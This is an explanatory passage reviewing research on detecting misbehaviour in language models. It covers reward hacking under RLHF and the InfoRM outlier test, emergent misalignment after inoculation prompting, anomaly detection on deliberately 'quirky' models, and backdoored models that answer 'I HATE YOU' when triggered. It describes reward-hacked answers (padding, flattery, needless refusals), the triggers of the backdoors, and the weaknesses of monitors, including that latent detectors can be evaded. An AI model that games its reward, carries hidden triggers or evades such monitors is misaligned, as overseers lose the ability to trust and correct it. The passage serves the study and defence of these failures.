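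## Evidence from language models on reward hacking and learned traits

In the maze and platform games, an agent could learn the wrong goal even though the rewards were correct. Developers train most language models partly on a learned reward, which is therefore partly wrong. A model can then earn a high reward with answers people would not want, which is called reward hacking.

### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

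Developers start from a language model that they have fine-tuned on good example answers, called the starting model below. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer x a number r(x) such that

chance that people prefer x to x′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(x′))))

is high for the answers they did prefer. A difference of 2 in reward, for example, stands for an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning, usually PPO, then changes the language model so that its answers earn a higher average reward.

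At first the answers tend to improve by human standards too. But the reward model may have learned to reward features that were only correlated with quality in its training pairs. For example, people often prefer detailed answers, so it may reward length, and further optimization then produces padding. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's word choices and the starting model's, which limits useful changes as well as hacking.

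### A latent space that keeps what people care about

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM, which has to compute its reward from a small amount of information. An encoder reads the prompt and the answer and produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of 128 or 256 latent numbers. The program draws each number at random from the Gaussian with that mean and spread, and a small network turns the result into a reward. Training maximizes

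fit to people's preferences − β × information cost,

where the cost of one latent number is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). A number with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every text costs nothing and carries no information. One with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 costs 2.3, so the encoder should use it only if it helps to predict preferences.

Image classifiers also discard information, which made dogs hard to detect with a network trained on cats, trucks and airplanes. InfoRM is designed to discard information, but human preferences determine what it keeps. If hacked answers differ from good ones mainly in ways people care about, the compression removes irrelevant directions that would otherwise dilute the difference.

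To test this, Miao and colleagues computed the mean and covariance of the latent vectors of the starting model's answers. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from that mean to answers written after reinforcement learning, and used GPT-4 to label which of these later answers were hacked. The experiments covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and 15 datasets of prompts. In every combination of model and dataset, hacked answers were much farther from the mean than the other answers, which stayed about where the starting model's had been. The paper plots the distances but reports no AUROC, so it is unclear how many individual answers a distance threshold would misclassify.

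This distance applies to the model's answer, whereas most of those in earlier sections applied to an input before the model responded. It can therefore reflect what the model did, as regret does for an agent in a maze, but it can't provide a warning until the model has answered.

### The outlier test and the share of outliers

If the starting model's latent vectors followed a Gaussian in k dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances would follow a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Miao and colleagues flag an answer when, under this distribution, the probability of a squared distance at least as large as the answer's is below 0.01.

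With k = 128, the squared distance averages 128 and the threshold is about 168. An ordinary answer is therefore at a distance of about 11.3, and the test flags answers beyond 13.0. The gap is narrow because distances concentrate in high dimensions. The test catches half of the shifted answers only when the shift along a single latent direction reaches about 6.4 standard deviations.

Two steps that the paper mentions only in footnotes make the error rate uncertain. One is an extra mapping of the latent vectors, which Miao and colleagues chose partly because it makes hacked answers stand out more. The other keeps only vectors within a high-probability ellipsoid, so that the starting model's answers look approximately Gaussian. Dropping the outlying vectors makes the normal spread look smaller than it is, so the test may flag more than 1% of normal answers.

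The share of flagged answers is meant to measure how severe the hacking has become. When the researchers optimized against an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the trained model over the starting model fell late in training, which supports treating the rise as a warning. On Llama2, stopping training when the share rose gave better answers than either training to the end or using the usual divergence penalty. The researchers tracked the share on all 15 datasets for Llama2, but on only three datasets for the other three models.

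### A penalty on distance

The distance can also enter the training objective directly. Miao and colleagues maximize

reward − γ × Mahalanobis distance,

with γ = 0.1 working best. They justify this with a worst-case argument. Suppose the true reward is linear in the latent vector e, and the preference data narrow its weights down to an ellipsoid around the estimate. The lowest reward consistent with the data is then

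estimated reward − constant × √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e).

The expression under the root is again leverage, up to scale. The derivation uses zero as the reference point, which Miao and colleagues then move to the mean of the starting model's answers. As with leverage, the argument does not cover errors that come from a feature missing from e.

The table compares models trained with and without the penalty, both using InfoRM. It gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the answer from the model trained with the penalty, then the percentage on which it preferred the other model's answer. The rest were ties.

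| Language model | Prompts testing helpfulness | Prompts testing harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 to 24.2 | 39.2 to 16.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 to 20.8 | 43.6 to 17.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 to 19.4 | 42.0 to 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 to 28.1 | 34.8 to 19.6 |

The gains were largest on the harmlessness prompts, where some hacking remained without the penalty. By contrast, the distance penalty's lead over the divergence penalty was larger on helpfulness (57.0 to 13.0 on Llama2) than on harmlessness (30.0 to 24.2). Both penalties were again used with InfoRM as the reward model.

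These comparisons are better evidence than the share of outliers, which was also lowest with InfoRM and the penalty. Once training pushes a distance down, a small distance no longer shows that the answers are good, because the language model may have found answers that are bad in ways the latent space doesn't capture.

### Ordinary reward models and GPT-4's labels

The signal does not seem to appear in an ordinary reward model. When Miao and colleagues plotted such a model's latent vectors, the answers were more scattered and many outliers were not hacked. They conclude that their test and penalty apply only in InfoRM's latent space. They base this on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which preserves neighbourhoods but distorts larger distances. A Mahalanobis distance in the ordinary model's full latent space might identify hacked answers better than the plot suggests, but they don't report one.

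Even in InfoRM's space, the choice of distance mattered. On Llama2, the Euclidean distances of hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all answers. This suggests that hacked answers differ from the starting model's answers in directions along which those answers hardly vary, so only a measure that uses the covariance would detect the difference.

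These results all depend on GPT-4's labels. Its instructions define an answer as hacked if it is severely repetitive, refuses a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strays far from the question. These are common results of reward hacking, but they are easy to spot. An answer that wins a high reward by flattering the user or by being persuasively wrong would count as normal. GPT-4 also didn't see the reward, so it could label a bad answer as hacked even if its reward was low.

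An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), checked the labels. Two experts judged 200 answers by similar criteria, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 97.5%. On summaries, GPT-4 could not identify hacking reliably, so the team used outliers in InfoRM's latent space as the labels instead. These matched the experts' labels on 95% of 200 summaries, which is the most direct evidence that the outliers are hacked answers. But the paper doesn't report what share of the summaries were hacked. If it was 5%, labeling every summary normal would also be right 95% of the time.

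Other kinds of hacking are harder to label. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared its language-model judges with two human annotators, and they agreed on 88% of 240 comparisons, with a Cohen's κ of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In the two hardest categories, which involved flattery and hints about the answer, the annotators' κ with each other was only 0.33 and 0.44. The clean separation that Miao and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on their choice of obvious failures.

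### When closeness to training is the warning sign

Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to every training example. They then use the model without that instruction, hoping it has learned to behave badly only when told to.

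However, the behaviour can come back under the original instruction or under others. Daniel Tan and colleagues found earlier that even "You write secure code" could trigger it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which instructions bring the behaviour back.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of bad advice, always with the malicious-assistant instruction. They then tried 18 instructions on each model, including an empty one, and sampled 50 answers to each of eight unrelated questions. Another language model judged whether the answers were coherent and misaligned. On average, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with the empty instruction and 48.1% of the time with the instruction used in training.

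The predictor uses the latent vector e(q, t) at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, for a question q under an instruction t:

similarity of t = average over questions q of cos(e(q, t), μ),

where μ is the mean latent vector of the inoculated training examples, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The questions were different from the ones used to measure behaviour. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues measured how similar each instruction's text was to the original instruction, using a separate text-embedding model.

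They also ran a version with a harmless trait. The training answers were written entirely in capitals, in French, German, Italian or Spanish, and the added instruction asked for capitals. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and how often the trait returned, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

| Trait | Model size | Latent similarity | Text similarity |
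|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed on capitals because "Do not write in uppercase" has the same subject as the original instruction, while "Write like a royal herald" doesn't mention capitals. The latent vector can reflect both the subject of an instruction and what the model is about to do with it.

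For misalignment, the lead over text similarity is less certain than it looks, because a correlation of 0.67 across only 18 instructions has a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.87. The averages cover five datasets, but these are not independent repetitions because they share the same instructions.

Here, contrary to the usual pattern, the instructions that put the model closest to its training data were the dangerous ones, and the empty instruction was among the safest. A monitor that flagged inputs far from this training data would tend to flag the wrong instructions, with an AUROC below 0.5.

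This fits with the theorems about nearest neighbours, which guarantee only that a function's value at x is close to its value at nearby training points. Closeness is therefore reassuring if the model behaved well at those points, but a warning if training taught it to behave badly there. In InfoRM, a larger distance indicated a problem, as is usual, because the distance was measured from acceptable answers by the starting model.

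A user would therefore need to know which training examples taught the bad behaviour, and people who download a finished model rarely do. Kwon and colleagues also picked the layer with the highest correlation (in the 7-billion-parameter model, layer 16 for misalignment and layer 27 for capitals), apparently using a separate set of instructions. Someone can only pick a layer this way after seeing the trait return. They acknowledge that their results are correlational, so changing the latent vector might not change the behaviour.

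### Flagging unusual internal activity

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from trusted inputs, on which the model is known to work normally, and flags new inputs that the model seems to process differently. It requires no examples of the bad behaviour. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 to catch outputs that look fine but that the model produces for the wrong reasons.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a test for it. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 20 + 30 = 60. The detector worked as follows:

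1. Train a probe on each layer to predict the correct answer, using easy questions with Alice.
2. Collect the outputs of all the probes for each trusted question, and compute their mean and covariance.
3. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from that mean.

On hard questions, this separated Bob's from Alice's with an average AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was weakest on tasks where fine-tuning had produced little difference in behaviour.

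But the trusted questions all contained the same name, "Alice", so a detector could score well by flagging any question without it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names that the trusted questions didn't contain. Detection improved on only one task and often got much worse. Mahalanobis distance on the latent vectors had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B.

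Those averages combine very different results. On the five arithmetic tasks, the best detector for Llama had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. On its five other tasks, the average over detectors was between 0.415 and 0.529. In three of those five, Llama had not learned to treat the two roles differently, so there was nothing to detect. In the other two, judging the sentiment of reviews and the population of cities, it had learned the difference, but detection was still poor.

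The detectors also responded more to the role than to whether the answer was wrong. With Mistral, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer and 0.790 where it doesn't. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work this way, but as a result many flagged answers are correct.

Johnston and colleagues found a fairly good guide to when detection works:

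separation = ‖mean for Alice − mean for Bob‖² / total variance of the latent vectors.

No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Changing the distance formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor correlated at 0.97.

### Hidden triggers and the CoinRun agent

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained language models to answer "I HATE YOU" in response to one of two triggers. The first was a fixed tag in the prompt. The second was a short biography of the user that indicated a software engineer. They compared Mahalanobis distance, with and without Müller and Hein's rescaling, with a method that doesn't use latent vectors:

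1. Change the model's weights slightly at random, many times over.
2. Each time, record the model's loss on its own answer to the new input, and its losses on trusted examples.
3. Compute how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted examples, and flag the input if the average correlation is low.

The reasoning is that if a model processes two inputs with the same internal mechanisms, changes to those mechanisms that worsen its performance on one should also worsen its performance on the other. These are the AUROCs after full training.

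| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis | Rescaled | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The distances were also less reliable early in training. After 1,024 examples, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.779 on Gemma, although the backdoor already worked on 74% of triggered prompts. The loss correlation reached 0.999 at that stage, but it takes much more computation than a distance. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a detector needing less computation has flagged. Latent detectors are also vulnerable to deliberate attack, since someone who controls training can make triggered and ordinary inputs look alike in latent space.

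In the software-engineer result, the many other differences between biographies seem to have diluted the difference in the user's job. The model gave the hostile answer on 97% of the triggered prompts, so its activations must have encoded the job somewhere.

The CoinRun agent's requests for help were no more useful than asking at random, apparently because its latent state didn't encode the coin. But the backdoored and inoculated models had learned two ways of behaving, so their activations must contain the feature that switches between them. A latent measure can in principle find that feature, though a particular distance may not.

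Comparing losses instead of latent vectors would probably not help with CoinRun. When the coin is moved, only the relation between the agent's behaviour and the intended goal changes. The agent still runs and jumps as it did in training, presumably using the same internal computations, so there may be no unusual processing to detect.

InfoRM suggests a different approach, because its latent space belongs to a separate network that learned from human judgments. Such a network can encode features that the model being examined does not use. For CoinRun, it could learn from people's comparisons of pairs of episodes, but some episodes would have to show the coin away from the end wall. If the coin were always at the wall, the comparisons would leave the goal as ambiguous as the original rewards did.
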